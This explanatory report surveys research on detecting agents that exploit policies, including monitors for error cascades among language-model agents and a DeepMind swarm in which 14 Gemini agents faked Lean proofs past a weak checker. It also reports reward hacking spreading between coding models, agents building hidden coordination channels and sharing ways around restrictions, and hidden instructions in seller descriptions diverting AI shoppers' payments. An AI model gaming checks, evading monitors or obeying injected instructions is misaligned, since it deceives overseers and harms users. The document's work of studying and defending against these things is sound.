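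The researchers trained the detector to update quickly by having it practise adjusting to one strategy at a time from 20 labelled examples, half of them from imposters. Only its final layers change during an update, which takes seconds. One update raised F1 by 0.193 on average and helped on 43 of the 62 new strategies. A detector with ordinary training started from nearly the same F1, but an update raised its score by only 0.025 on average and helped on 20 strategies. The main experiments did not evolve new imposters against the updated detector.

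### Training a detector against opponents that learn

A more demanding test is to freeze the detector and train new opponents specifically to get past it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, did this with detectors of Twitter accounts that belong to state-backed influence campaigns. The detector reads an account's posts one by one, with their text, type, timing and the reactions they received. After each post it can wait for more, flag the account or pass it as ordinary. In training it earns 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for flagging an ordinary account, loses 2 for passing a campaign account, and loses a small amount for each wait.

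The full method has four steps:

1. Fit simulated accounts to the posting habits in 12 archived campaigns.
2. Train simulated accounts and detectors against each other in turn, in separate games with different starting points and goals. In one of the ten games the accounts stay fixed.
3. Play the accounts from every game against the detectors from every game, and rank the accounts by how often the detectors miss them.
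4. Train a new detector on all the accounts, starting with the easiest to catch.

Tian and Rizoiu compared this detector with simpler ones. They froze each detector and trained new accounts to evade it for 100 rounds, from three different starting points. The last column below gives the worst of the three results.

| Detector trained on | Missed | False alarms | Average steps to a flag | Missed after a fresh attack |
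|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 43% | 12% | 4.8 | 81% |
| Learning accounts with one starting point | 29% | 13% | 6.2 | 64% |
| Accounts from all ten games, random order | 22% | 11% | 5.8 | 37% |
| Accounts from all ten games, easiest first | 15% | 10% | 5.1 | 23% |

The fresh attack can't affect the false-alarm rate, because neither the detector nor the ordinary accounts change. The detector trained on one kind of learning account missed only 31% of new accounts with the same starting point, but did poorly against the others. This resembles the KataGo repairs, which stopped the adversary they were aimed at but failed against a new one. Training on a varied population gave much better protection than any repair gave KataGo. But the new accounts had only 100 rounds to learn and could vary only a few features of their posts, so a longer or freer attack might do more damage.

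In an ordinary test, on new accounts from the campaigns used in training, the full method had an F1 of 0.91 and the detector trained on archives alone had 0.90. On real campaigns by actors that were not in either detector's training data, the full method scored 0.81 and the archive-only detector scored 0.62. IOHunter, an existing detector that also uses links between accounts, scored 0.79 on unseen actors, so the full method's advantage over the best alternative there was small.

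Half the accounts in the F1 tests belonged to campaigns, a much larger share than normal. If only 1% did, 92% of the accounts flagged by the full method would be innocent, given its miss and false-alarm rates. The real figure may be lower, because the researchers chose ordinary accounts that matched the campaigns in topic and activity, and these are probably harder to recognize as innocent than most. But even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most flags would be wrong if only 1% of accounts belonged to campaigns.

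Tian and Rizoiu also tried to predict which groups a detector will perform poorly on by measuring how much two groups differ in their posting habits, which needs no labels. Detectors generally transferred worse between groups that differed more, with a correlation of −0.58 across 18 pairs. But one campaign had habits close to those of a group in the training data, and the detector trained on archives still missed 58% of its accounts when set to a 10% false-alarm rate. A designer could use the measure to decide which groups to test first, but shouldn't assume that a detector will work well on a group because it resembles one in the training data.

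### Cascades among language-model agents

All these detectors look for a particular culprit, but a cascade can start from an honest mistake. When language-model agents work on a task together, each uses what the others have written, so a false statement can pass from one to the next until the whole group relies on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the same way as the spread of a disease. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on a particular false statement in round $t$. Then

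$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product covers every agent $j$ whose output agent $i$ reads. The spread rate $\beta$ is the chance that an agent picks up the error from one such source in one round, and $\delta$ is the rate at which agents drop or correct it. While few agents have the error, it grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A)>\delta$$

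where $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the network multiplies influence. If everyone reads everyone else, it is one less than the number of agents. With five agents and the values that the researchers fitted to a decentralised network, 0.37 for $\beta$ and 0.025 for $\delta$, the left side is 1.48 and about 60 times the right. An error in such a group is very likely to spread.

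The criterion is misleading for one common layout, a chain with no loops in which each agent reads only the one before it. In that case $\rho(A)$ is zero, so the criterion predicts no growth, but an error by the first agent can still reach the last.

Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in six widely used frameworks for running groups of agents. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even where one agent was assigned to review the work. In two frameworks where one agent coordinated the rest, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

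In separate attack tests, a plain false claim usually failed, but the same claim presented as company policy or an urgent security fix succeeded at least 77% of the time in five of the six frameworks. So $\beta$ depends on the wording of the message as well as on the agents, and a value estimated from accidental errors may be far too low for deliberate ones.

The criterion shows that a group is vulnerable, but not whether anything has gone wrong. For live use, the researchers built a layer that screens each message before other agents receive it. The layer splits the message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence. The designer can have the layer check all the remaining claims, check only those from influential agents, or pass them on labeled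 as uncertain. The layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. That figure doesn't count true claims that the layer delayed or rejected, and the study excludes attackers that adapt.

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, look at the pattern of influence without checking whether any claim is true. Their monitor takes in the agents' messages, shared memory, use of tools and records of what they executed. After each turn, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's, beyond what the second agent's own history already predicts. It combines these estimates into a matrix and calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. These give the strength of the strongest pattern of influence and of the next strongest. The spectral gap is

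$$g=1-\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

A healthy group can be very active and still have a large gap, for instance if most influence flows out from a coordinator. The monitor starts watching for a cascade when total influence and $\lambda_1$ both grow while the gap shrinks. Suppose $\lambda_1$ rises from 2 to 2.5 and $\lambda_2$ from 0.4 to 1.5. Total influence rises from 2.4 to 4 and the gap $g$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the monitor starts watching. It can declare a cascade at once if a strong enough path of influence also runs through the group. Otherwise it waits $1/g$ turns, rounded up to three here, and declares a cascade if the warning signs are present in at least half of them.

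Both routes also require either influence spread over several channels or a "phase shift", meaning that the relative change in $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ is larger than the absolute change. Since this ratio can't exceed 1, practically any change in it counts as a phase shift, so the requirement as published rules out almost nothing. Venkatesh and colleagues report that adding the phase shift improved detection, so their program may use it differently from the formula.

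The tests of CASPIAN covered 727 scenarios, 558 of them with attacks, in each of four frameworks. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, CASPIAN caught 79% of attacks on average, and 74% within five turns of the start. In one framework, AutoGen, it caught 87%, compared with 65% for the best rival network monitor and 71% for a language model that judged the complete record afterwards. When CASPIAN used only messages, its overall rate fell to 61%, so much of the evidence was in memory, tools and execution.

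CASPIAN also tries to identify the agents responsible. It named the correct source in 73% to 86% of cascades, depending on the framework and test set, but named the source, the main amplifier and the main relay all correctly in only 33% to 51%. A designer could reasonably pause a group on this evidence, but would need more before blaming a particular agent. Venkatesh and colleagues leave to future work the problem of attackers that learn to evade the monitor.

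Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, combine the content of messages with the shape of the network. They turn each message into an embedding and estimate the influence between two agents from how similar their messages are and how fluent the sender's text is. For each link they then calculate the Ollivier–Ricci curvature:

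$$\kappa_{ij}=1-\frac{W_1(m_i,m_j)}{d(i,j)}$$

Here $m_i$ describes how influence is spread among agent $i$'s neighbours, $W_1$ is how far this spread must be moved to turn it into agent $j$'s, and $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the two agents. The curvature is close to 1 when both agents have the same neighbours, since little needs moving, and this is a sign of redundant links. It is negative when the link is the only bridge between two groups, a sign of a bottleneck. A model trained on normal runs predicts the next messages and curvatures, and the monitor raises an alarm when the combined prediction error is unusually large.

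The tests used groups of 12 to 15 agents, with about 2,000 normal runs and 2,000 that went wrong. The AUC for detecting attacks was 0.88. Curvature alone was unreliable, because agents that cooperate closely can also produce high curvature. During healthy periods of close cooperation, a monitor based only on curvature raised false alarms 32% of the time, compared with 7% for the combined monitor.

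### Which warning comes first

| Monitor | First sign | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' criterion | Errors would spread faster than agents correct them | Can precede any error |
| Xie and colleagues' screening layer | A claim contradicts the confirmed record or is missing from it | When an agent sends the claim |
| CASPIAN | Influence grows and the spectral gap shrinks | Within five turns of the attack in 74% of cases |
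| Luo and colleagues' monitor | Messages and network stop changing together in the usual way | 10.2 rounds before the first visible violation, for attacks |

The last two timings are measured from different events. CASPIAN's is counted forward from the attack, while Luo and colleagues count back from the first message that is openly harmful or breaks a rule. A lead of ten rounds would mean detection two rounds after the attack if that message came 12 rounds after it, but 20 rounds after the attack if the message came after 30. The published figures therefore don't show which monitor is faster.

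The screening layer can act earliest once an error exists, because it can stop a false claim before a second agent uses it. Acting early is valuable. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a correction at step 2 came after one round of contaminated work, compared with nearly four rounds for a correction at step 6. But the layer needs something to check the claim against, and many exploits, such as always choosing paper, involve no false claim. CASPIAN and Luo and colleagues' monitor could in principle detect such behaviour spreading through a group, but only after it has begun to spread.

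### From staged attacks to unplanned adaptation

Luo and colleagues provide the only direct comparison between attacks and failures that no attacker caused. They put ordinary groups under strain with limited memory, slow responses and too many roles. The AUC fell only from 0.88 for attacks to 0.83 for these failures, but the average lead time fell from 10.2 rounds to 3.4. For a monitor that used only the text, the lead time fell from 5.8 rounds to 0.4. The lead times may not be strictly comparable, because Luo and colleagues measure them back from the first visible violation but report that these failures contained none. The 3.4 rounds presumably refers to the time before the task failed.

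The result is still a good reason to expect less warning than the attack experiments suggest. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because these groups failed from overload and none of their members had learned to profit from a policy.

A staged attack also has a definite start and usually a single culprit. If hundreds of players discover an exploit over several months, there may be no sudden change in influence for CASPIAN to detect, and a moving baseline can shift along with the gradual change. Comparing agents with their peers stops working once most of them have learned the exploit.

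In unplanned adaptation, most agents who pick up an exploit aren't trying to hide it, but results from the Twitter archives suggest that this makes detection only slightly easier. Standard detectors had an average F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 on the actor they were trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on a different one. Tian and Rizoiu note that no operator in the archived data was trying to avoid the detectors, so unfamiliar behaviour was enough for detection to fail.

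The false-alarm rates are probably the results least applicable to real populations. Many innocent agents in a real population change their behaviour in response to a policy, but the innocent agents in these tests did not. They were frozen teammates, archived accounts or groups doing standard tasks. The ranking of methods is more likely to hold in real populations. For example, training on varied opponents helped against both simulated accounts and real campaigns by new actors.

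A designer can estimate the false-alarm rate by running a detector on its own population for a while without acting on the alarms, and investigating a sample of them. Estimating the miss rate is harder because it requires known cases of exploitation, as does updating the detector. The chess detector needed ten examples from each new kind of imposter. If nobody planned the exploit, someone has to find those examples before the detector can learn from them.

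## Simulated populations: how an exploit spreads and who opposes it

In most tests of detectors, researchers plant the exploiter themselves. With a simulated population, they can instead put many agents under one rule and watch whether any agent finds a weakness, which agents copy it and which ones object. Google DeepMind published the most detailed example in September 2026, although its researchers had set out to study how agents collaborate.

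### One hundred agents and a weak checker

The paper is *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues. The figures below come from press accounts of it, which agree on the main numbers.

In *Can AI agents police each other?*, Kumari (2026) describes 100 agents, all running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that had to prove 71 mathematical statements. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The agents could post on a public board and send one another private messages. When an automatic checker accepted a proof, the system added it to a library that every agent could read and locked the problem so that no other agent could claim it.

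The instructions required genuine proofs, with "zero credit" for any attempt to bypass verification. Only the checker enforced this. It looked for banned commands, changes to the fixed parts of the file and compilation errors, but it didn't fully test whether a proof established the intended statement. The checker was a frozen policy, and an agent that got past it with an empty proof was exploiting it.

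Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the paper's timeline. The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, and then one of them, prover-theta, found a weakness in the checker. Within 27 minutes, the agents had faked proofs of the other 34 problems. The pace rose from one problem every 92 seconds to one every 48. That comparison probably understates how much the exploit sped up the agents, because the problems ranged from simple exercises to conjectures that nobody had proved, and the agents probably finished the easy ones first.

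Paglieri and colleagues sort the agents into four groups:

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the exploit despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on genuine proofs |

The 14% in the title of The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* includes both the exploiters and the converts. The figure is correct, but it makes the agents look more resistant than they were, because 62 of them were unaware of the exploit and so never had a choice to make. Of the 38 that noticed it, 14 (37%) used it. The run ended when there were no problems left, so it doesn't show where the spread would have stopped.

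### Spread by copying

The system published each of Prover-theta's accepted files in a library that other agents browsed for useful methods, so they found the fake proofs without Prover-theta having to tell them. They worked out the trick and wrote it into their own reference files, and some also passed it on in private messages. A single file was enough to learn this exploit, whereas a skilled player needed records of several games to learn the one against KataGo.

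A shared library can spread a method quickly. If it holds five fake proofs and 37 genuine ones, an agent that opens ten files at random has about a 76% chance of opening at least one fake. If the library held one file per problem, nearly half of its files were fake by the end of the run. Since 62 agents still hadn't noticed, they can't have read much of it during the last half-hour. The Next Web reports that they were busy with hard proofs until no problems were left. How fast an exploit spreads therefore depends partly on how often agents look at one another's work, which a designer can measure in advance.

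Agents that knew the trick didn't always use it. The five converts held back at first. They seem to have changed their behaviour because they began to doubt that the threat would be carried out, and because honest work was no longer worthwhile.

One convert wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff" after the checker had accepted other agents' fakes. One or two examples are enough to reach that conclusion. Suppose an agent thinks the threat is equally likely to be real or empty, and that a real one would stop 90% of fake proofs. After it sees one fake accepted, it should put the chance of a real threat at 9%, and after two at 1%. This reasoning could be wrong, because the organisers could have cancelled the credit afterwards, but waiting to find out put an agent at a disadvantage.

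Honest agents were at a disadvantage because each problem was locked once another agent had received credit for it. If fake proofs took the 34 problems at a steady rate over 27 minutes, an agent that needed 18 minutes from the start of that period to finish a genuine proof would lose its problem two times in three. The technology site tbreak describes an agent that tried to win "with math alone" and started cheating after others claimed its problems first. Each new cheater made the remaining problems run out faster, which put more pressure on the agents that were still honest. This cascade would have been much weaker if two agents could have earned credit for the same problem.

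### Opposition through the same library

Some agents opposed the exploit, although they had not been instructed to. The whistleblowers among them also learned of it from the library. Prover-beta lost a hard problem, looked up the winning file and saw that it proved nothing. It messaged three other agents, filed formal complaints and refused to resume work until the organisers restored the system's integrity, which they did not do during the run. Prover-rho privately confirmed that the exploit worked but did not use it. It posted a public warning, reported the flaw and left the simulation. Other agents asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several proposed a better checker that would compare the final theorem with the intended one instead of banning more commands.

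The library could serve both groups because a fake proof must contain the trick to pass, so anyone who could learn the trick from the file could also recognise it as a trick. If the library had listed only who solved which problem, copying would have been slower, but the whistleblowers would have had little evidence except the sudden increase in speed. A designer watching only a chart of solved problems would have had the same limited evidence, and might well have mistaken the faster pace for progress.

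Paglieri and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't respond to such a case by cutting off communication. The Indian Express quotes them as arguing that a lack of legitimate channels encourages agents to build hidden ones. The same article contrasts the swarm's open channels with those that OpenAI agents improvised to coordinate in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents also copy exploits outside experiments. Clark describes another case, from June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions.

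It is harder to say whether open channels reduce cheating overall. They let agents in the swarm oppose the exploit, but most or all of the agents that copied it also learned it through them. Without the library, prover-theta would still have cheated, though perhaps far fewer other agents would have. Only a second set of runs, without the library, could show which effect is larger.

### Why the opposition failed

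The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14, but still no problems were left. This was partly because the exploit rewarded each agent that used it, while opposing it took time and earned nothing. An agent that stopped work in protest also left more problems for the cheats. A public warning may spread the exploit further if it describes the method, as prover-rho's briefly did. That warning also came late, since prover-rho wrote that all the problems had already been solved this way.

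The whistleblowers would have had to persuade nearly all the cheats to stop. The 14 cheats needed fewer than three problems each, on average, to take all 34. If half of them had been persuaded to stop at the outset, the other seven would have needed about five each. At the same speed per agent, that would have delayed the end by 27 minutes.

The whistleblowers couldn't remove a fake proof, reopen a problem, block another agent or impose a penalty. They could complain to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over. Paglieri and colleagues therefore call for institutions that agents can use to enforce rules, including graduated sanctions. Their experiment gives a good reason to try such institutions but doesn't test them, and other simulations suggest that they could go wrong in at least two ways.

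False accusations are a risk when agents can report one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies agents that compete for a limited total reward and can report each other for breaking a rule. In the simplest version, one report removes an agent, which then earns nothing. Suppose two sellers share 100 sales. Either can take all 100 by reporting the other, even if the other has done nothing wrong. The swarm's cheats could have used the same power to remove the whistleblowers. The paper also covers more robust mechanisms, and a designer would need one in a competition like the swarm's.

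Agents may also punish the wrong behaviour. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeats a well-known cooperation experiment with language models in place of people. Four players decide how many tokens to put in a shared pot, and each token returns 0.4 to every player, so it yields 1.6 for the group but only 0.4 for the contributor. The option to punish others sustains contributions among people, but it slightly reduced them among the models, at every model size tested. The punishment an agent received in one round was also almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12.

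This game differs greatly from the swarm, where the whistleblowers had a clear rule and a file that proved the offence. An agent that can't tell whom to punish in a sharing game may still be able to spot a fake proof. But the result is a reason not to assume that sanctions will work among agents just because they work among people.

### The limits of one case study

The timeline and the four percentages come from a single run. The Next Web and tbreak report that the same split appeared in independent runs, but don't say how many. This makes a freak result less likely but doesn't show how much the percentages vary. The hundred agents in one run aren't independent observations, because they read one another's files. If prover-theta had missed the weakness, the run might have ended with no cheats, or a different agent might have started the same chain later.

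The accounts also describe no comparison runs, which leaves several explanations untested:

| Comparison | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The same agents working alone | How many would find the exploit without help |
| No shared library, or a delay before files appear | How much of the cheating came from copying |
| Credit for every correct proof, not only the earliest | How much came from competition |
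| Organisers who answer complaints during the run | Whether opposition works when someone acts on it |
| Agents running different models | Whether the split is peculiar to Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The comparison with single agents bears on a wider claim by Huang, Jiang and colleagues in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, that groups of AI agents have failures that cannot be reduced to individual agents. The swarm may be an example, since five agents cheated only after others had. But some of the five might have found and used the weakness on their own, given enough hard problems and time.

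The whistleblowers' motives are just as uncertain. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) warns that behaviour alone can't show that a population has a social norm, because a norm depends on what members expect others to do and what they think others expect of them. The 24 whistleblowers may have shared these expectations, or each may simply have followed the ban in its own instructions. The difference would matter if the designer left the ban out. One whistleblower also wrote that the open problems had been planted as a test of alignment, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

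Later studies supply some of the missing comparisons. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tests copying in isolation. In its experiments, small models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training worked with stronger models that had not. The stronger models began to cheat too after contact through shared code and memory. This resembles how the exploit spread through the swarm's library, and it suggests that an agent needn't be especially capable to start the spread.

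*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) is far broader, with 17 preregistered experiments, six models and 20,111 agents (counting each agent once per round in experiments with several rounds). Every agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program, or stop and report the fault. Any agent that passed every test had therefore cheated, and the researchers could tell this without judging its intentions from its messages, as an observer of the swarm would have to.

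The paper presents its results as causal evidence that cheating arises and spreads among agents. Some experiments included planted teammates, which let researchers vary an agent's teammates while keeping the task the same. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task, so agents did not compete for a shrinking pool of problems unless the researchers added that competition. The set-up may therefore be less informative about the pressure that converted agents in the swarm.

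Opposition also appeared in *The Troy Moment* (2026), which gave groups of agents impossible tasks and a message board that carried no instructions about tests, limits or when to report a problem. In one exchange the paper presents as representative, an agent pointed out a contradiction in the task. A second agent, running a different company's model, checked the claim and turned it into a rule for the whole group, and others confirmed it. Agents running different models can therefore also develop and state rules for one another, though one selected exchange doesn't show how often they do.

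Results may vary greatly between models. Emergence AI ran five virtual towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days, four running on a single model each and one on a mixture. DigiconAsia reports sharply different outcomes, and *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes how some of the towns collapsed. This is a company's account of its own experiment, and with only five towns, chance could explain some of the differences. They are still a reason to be careful about applying the swarm's 14% to any other model.

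### Workers who time their income

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates a designer that keeps adjusting the policy while agents learn to get around it, whereas the swarm's checker never changed and no designer stepped in. The agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. A planner, which is also a learning program, sets tax rates for seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. The agents learn to earn as much as they can after tax for as little work as possible, while the planner learns to raise social welfare.

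High earners learned to move work from one year to another so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. They didn't hide any income, so this was not tax evasion. Whether such timing pays depends on the shape of the schedule. Let $T(z)$ be the tax on an income of $z$. A worker who earns $2z$ in one year and nothing in the next pays less than one who earns $z$ in both if

$$T(2z)+T(0)<2\,T(z)$$

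Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above. Someone who earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total, while someone who earns 200 and then nothing pays 60. With the rates reversed, the steady earner pays 20 and the other still pays 60, so concentrating income in one year loses money. This probably explains why Zheng and colleagues saw no gaming of this kind under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, where rates rise with income. The planner's own schedule had its highest rates for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates again above that, so concentrating income could still reduce the tax.

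In this simulation, accepting some exploitation was better than choosing a policy that nobody could exploit. The planner's schedule allowed more gaming than the US schedule or no tax at all, but it did better on both of the paper's measures of welfare. With four agents, it beat a standard formula from economic theory by 8% on a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Gaming reduced the planner's revenue, but its schedule still collected more than any of the alternatives.

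*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on how welfare is defined and on the assumption that agents have no responses outside the model. The simulated agents couldn't conceal income or move to another country, and the planner's advantage might shrink or disappear if they could. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that the results aren't ready for real policy.

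The simulation also shows how a response to a policy reaches agents that the policy doesn't directly affect. One of the upper tax brackets applied only to the most skilled builder. When the rate in that bracket rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less. A designer who studied each agent separately would miss this effect. An ordinary statistical estimate from the simulation's taxes and incomes gave a sensitivity of income to tax of about 0.87, but the standard formula gave its best results when the researchers set it to about 3. They attribute much of the gap to such interactions between agents.

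Timing also mattered for the planner. The researchers let the agents practise under random tax rates before the planner began to learn in earnest. When it started too early, it failed to improve, partly because it was reacting to agents that hadn't yet learned to respond sensibly. A designer who changes a live policy every few days may have the same problem, because the early response to a new rule can be a poor predictor of the eventual one.

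However, the AI Economist can't show how a trick spreads from one worker to another, because all the workers use a single neural network and differ only in what they observe, such as their own skill. Anything one worker learns changes the network for all of them at once. The DeepMind agents also shared a model, but its weights stayed fixed during the run, so a method could spread only when one agent found it in another's files or messages.

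### A habit that sellers could exploit

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which AI assistants shop for customers and other AI agents sell for businesses. Neither side learns. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant might search for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music, exchange messages with several restaurants, receive offers and pay for one.

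The assistants chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest seller, but in their mildest case (60% against 13.3%) the advantage is only 4.5-fold. The order of the search results mattered much less, at least for the stronger models.

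The habit persisted when assistants had more choice. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total welfare fell by 4% with one model, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with a third model. Bansal and colleagues suggest that assistants with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, and then accept a poor offer because it comes early.

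No seller in the experiment learned to use any of this, because the market was static. It is easy to see what a learning seller would do, though. Suppose three equally good restaurants compete for 100 customers, and the assistants take the first offer 80% of the time, the second 15% and the third 5%. If the offers arrive in random order, each restaurant gets about 33 customers. Now suppose a restaurant can buy a faster system that costs as much as the profit on 20 customers:

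| Restaurants with the faster system | Customers for each fast restaurant | Customers for each slow restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 |
| One | 80 | 10 |
| Two | 47.5 | 5 |
| All three | 33.3 | – |

The first restaurant to upgrade gains about 47 customers, the second about 38 and the third about 28. An upgrade costs the profit from 20 customers, so all three restaurants upgrade. Each then has as many customers as before but has paid for the upgrade, and the food is no better. Bansal and colleagues warn of this kind of arms race. It spreads without anyone copying a secret, because a slow restaurant that has lost its customers has good reason to look for the cause.

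The researchers also tested cruder ways to influence the assistants, by writing false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and hidden instructions into the businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden instructions often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business. But Sonnet 4.5 was among the models most prone to taking the first offer, and in some conditions it did so every time, so a model that resists deception may still have habits an honest competitor could exploit.

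None of these models is newer than 2025, and later ones may be more likely to wait for a second offer. If they aren't, accepting the first offer could be expensive, because thousands of customers may use the same model. A seller that learns how one customer's assistant chooses would also know how every other assistant using that model chooses.

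## Observation of deployed pricing, trading and dispatch algorithms

Observers of a deployed system see agents with real money at stake, some of whom have had years to study the policy. But the observers usually get only one history, and can't rerun it with one rule changed as researchers can with a simulated market. They also often have to infer the policy from outside because its owner keeps it private.

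### Amazon and the shops that match its prices

Many online shops use programs that match a rival's price. A rival that knows this can raise its own price without losing many customers. In a competition lawsuit filed in September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon did this on a large scale. A less redacted version of the complaint became public that November.

The FTC's complaint alleges that in the early 2010s Amazon found products on which other retailers reliably matched its price, even when it went up (ABC 17 News, *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*). In 2014 Amazon allegedly began using an algorithm called Project Nessie to identify these products, then raised their prices and waited for rivals to follow. The FTC says that Amazon kept the higher prices when rivals matched them, and that Nessie earned it more than $1 billion in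 excess profit (Fortune, 2023).

To see why this could be profitable, suppose Amazon buys a product for $18 and sells 100 a day at $20, for a daily profit of $200. At $22, it would sell 95 a day if its main rival followed, for a profit of $380, and 30 if the rival didn't, for a profit of $120. If Amazon could never reverse the increase, it would need at least a 31% chance of being followed. But if it reverses a failed increase after one day and keeps a successful one for 30, it loses $80 on a failure and gains $5,400 on a success, so even a 2% chance is enough. Predicting which rivals will follow would then mostly help Amazon avoid many failed increases that customers might notice.

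In this account, the rivals' matching rules are the policies, and Amazon is the agent that learned to exploit them. But a rival that follows also sells at $22, so it may gain too, and if it watched only its own profits, it would have no reason to change its rule. The harm falls on shoppers, who pay the higher price. Exploitability, as defined for zero-sum games, doesn't measure that harm.

Amazon denies the allegation. Courthouse News quotes its spokesman as saying Nessie was meant to stop price matching from producing prices "so low that they were unsustainable". He said Amazon ran it for a few years on some products, found that it didn't work as intended, and scrapped it several years ago.

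Matching rules can cause the problem he describes. According to former employees quoted by GeekWire, when Target held a sale, Amazon and other competitors lowered their prices to match. After the sale ended, they stayed at the low price because they were still matching one another.

Suppose Amazon and one other shop both match the lowest price they see elsewhere. Target cuts a product from $20 to $15, and both follow. When Target goes back to $20, Amazon and the other shop still see each other at $15, so both stay there. If Amazon overrides its rule and returns to $20, the other shop follows. But if another shop is also matching prices at $15, the increase fails, because the two shops Amazon needs to follow it each still see the other at $15. So even just to undo the effects of a sale, Amazon would have needed to predict who would follow it.

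Raising a price and waiting to see who follows is therefore consistent with both accounts. Knowing where prices ended up would help distinguish them. An increase from $15 back to $20 ends a lock-in, while an increase from $20 to $22 looks like exploitation, unless costs had also risen.

The $1 billion figure depends on what prices would have been without Nessie. The complaint alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off "during periods of heightened outside scrutiny", as Entrepreneur quotes it, and later switched it back on, so prices with it on and off could be compared. But those periods weren't chosen at random, and a company under scrutiny may also offer more discounts. If a product averaged $22 with Nessie on and $20 with it off, some of the $2 difference could be due to those discounts.

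The complaint also covers a separate algorithm that copies rivals' prices "to the penny" and never moves first, according to GeekWire. The FTC argues that this discourages discounts, since a shop that cuts its price wins few customers if Amazon copies the cut at once. The law firm BCLP notes that the court found the claim about this algorithm plausible, which lets it proceed but doesn't decide whether it is true.

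No court has ruled on the facts about Nessie. On 9 October 2026 the judge refused to delay the trial (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). A week later Amazon asked him to drop the Nessie claims (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). The trial, which the judge will decide without a jury, is set for 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*).

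### Two booksellers and a runaway price

The biology book whose price reached tens of millions of dollars on Amazon is a simpler case, because an outsider worked out both sellers' rules from their prices. Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist, told the story on his blog in 2011, in a passage reproduced in Using Data's *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)*. A researcher in his lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print, and found 15 used copies on Amazon from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

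Eisen began recording the prices of the two sellers with new copies, profnath and bordeebook. The Register (2011) quotes the pattern he found. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If $p_t$ is bordeebook's price after round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1}=1.270589\times 0.9983\times p_t\approx 1.268\,p_t$$

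At this rate the price doubles about every three days. If profnath charges $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's price is about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds raise it to $23.7 million. This matches the 18 April peak of $23,698,655.93 reported by The Scholarly Kitchen (2011). January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) says Eisen watched for ten days, from 8 to 18 April, so the two rules account for the whole rise.

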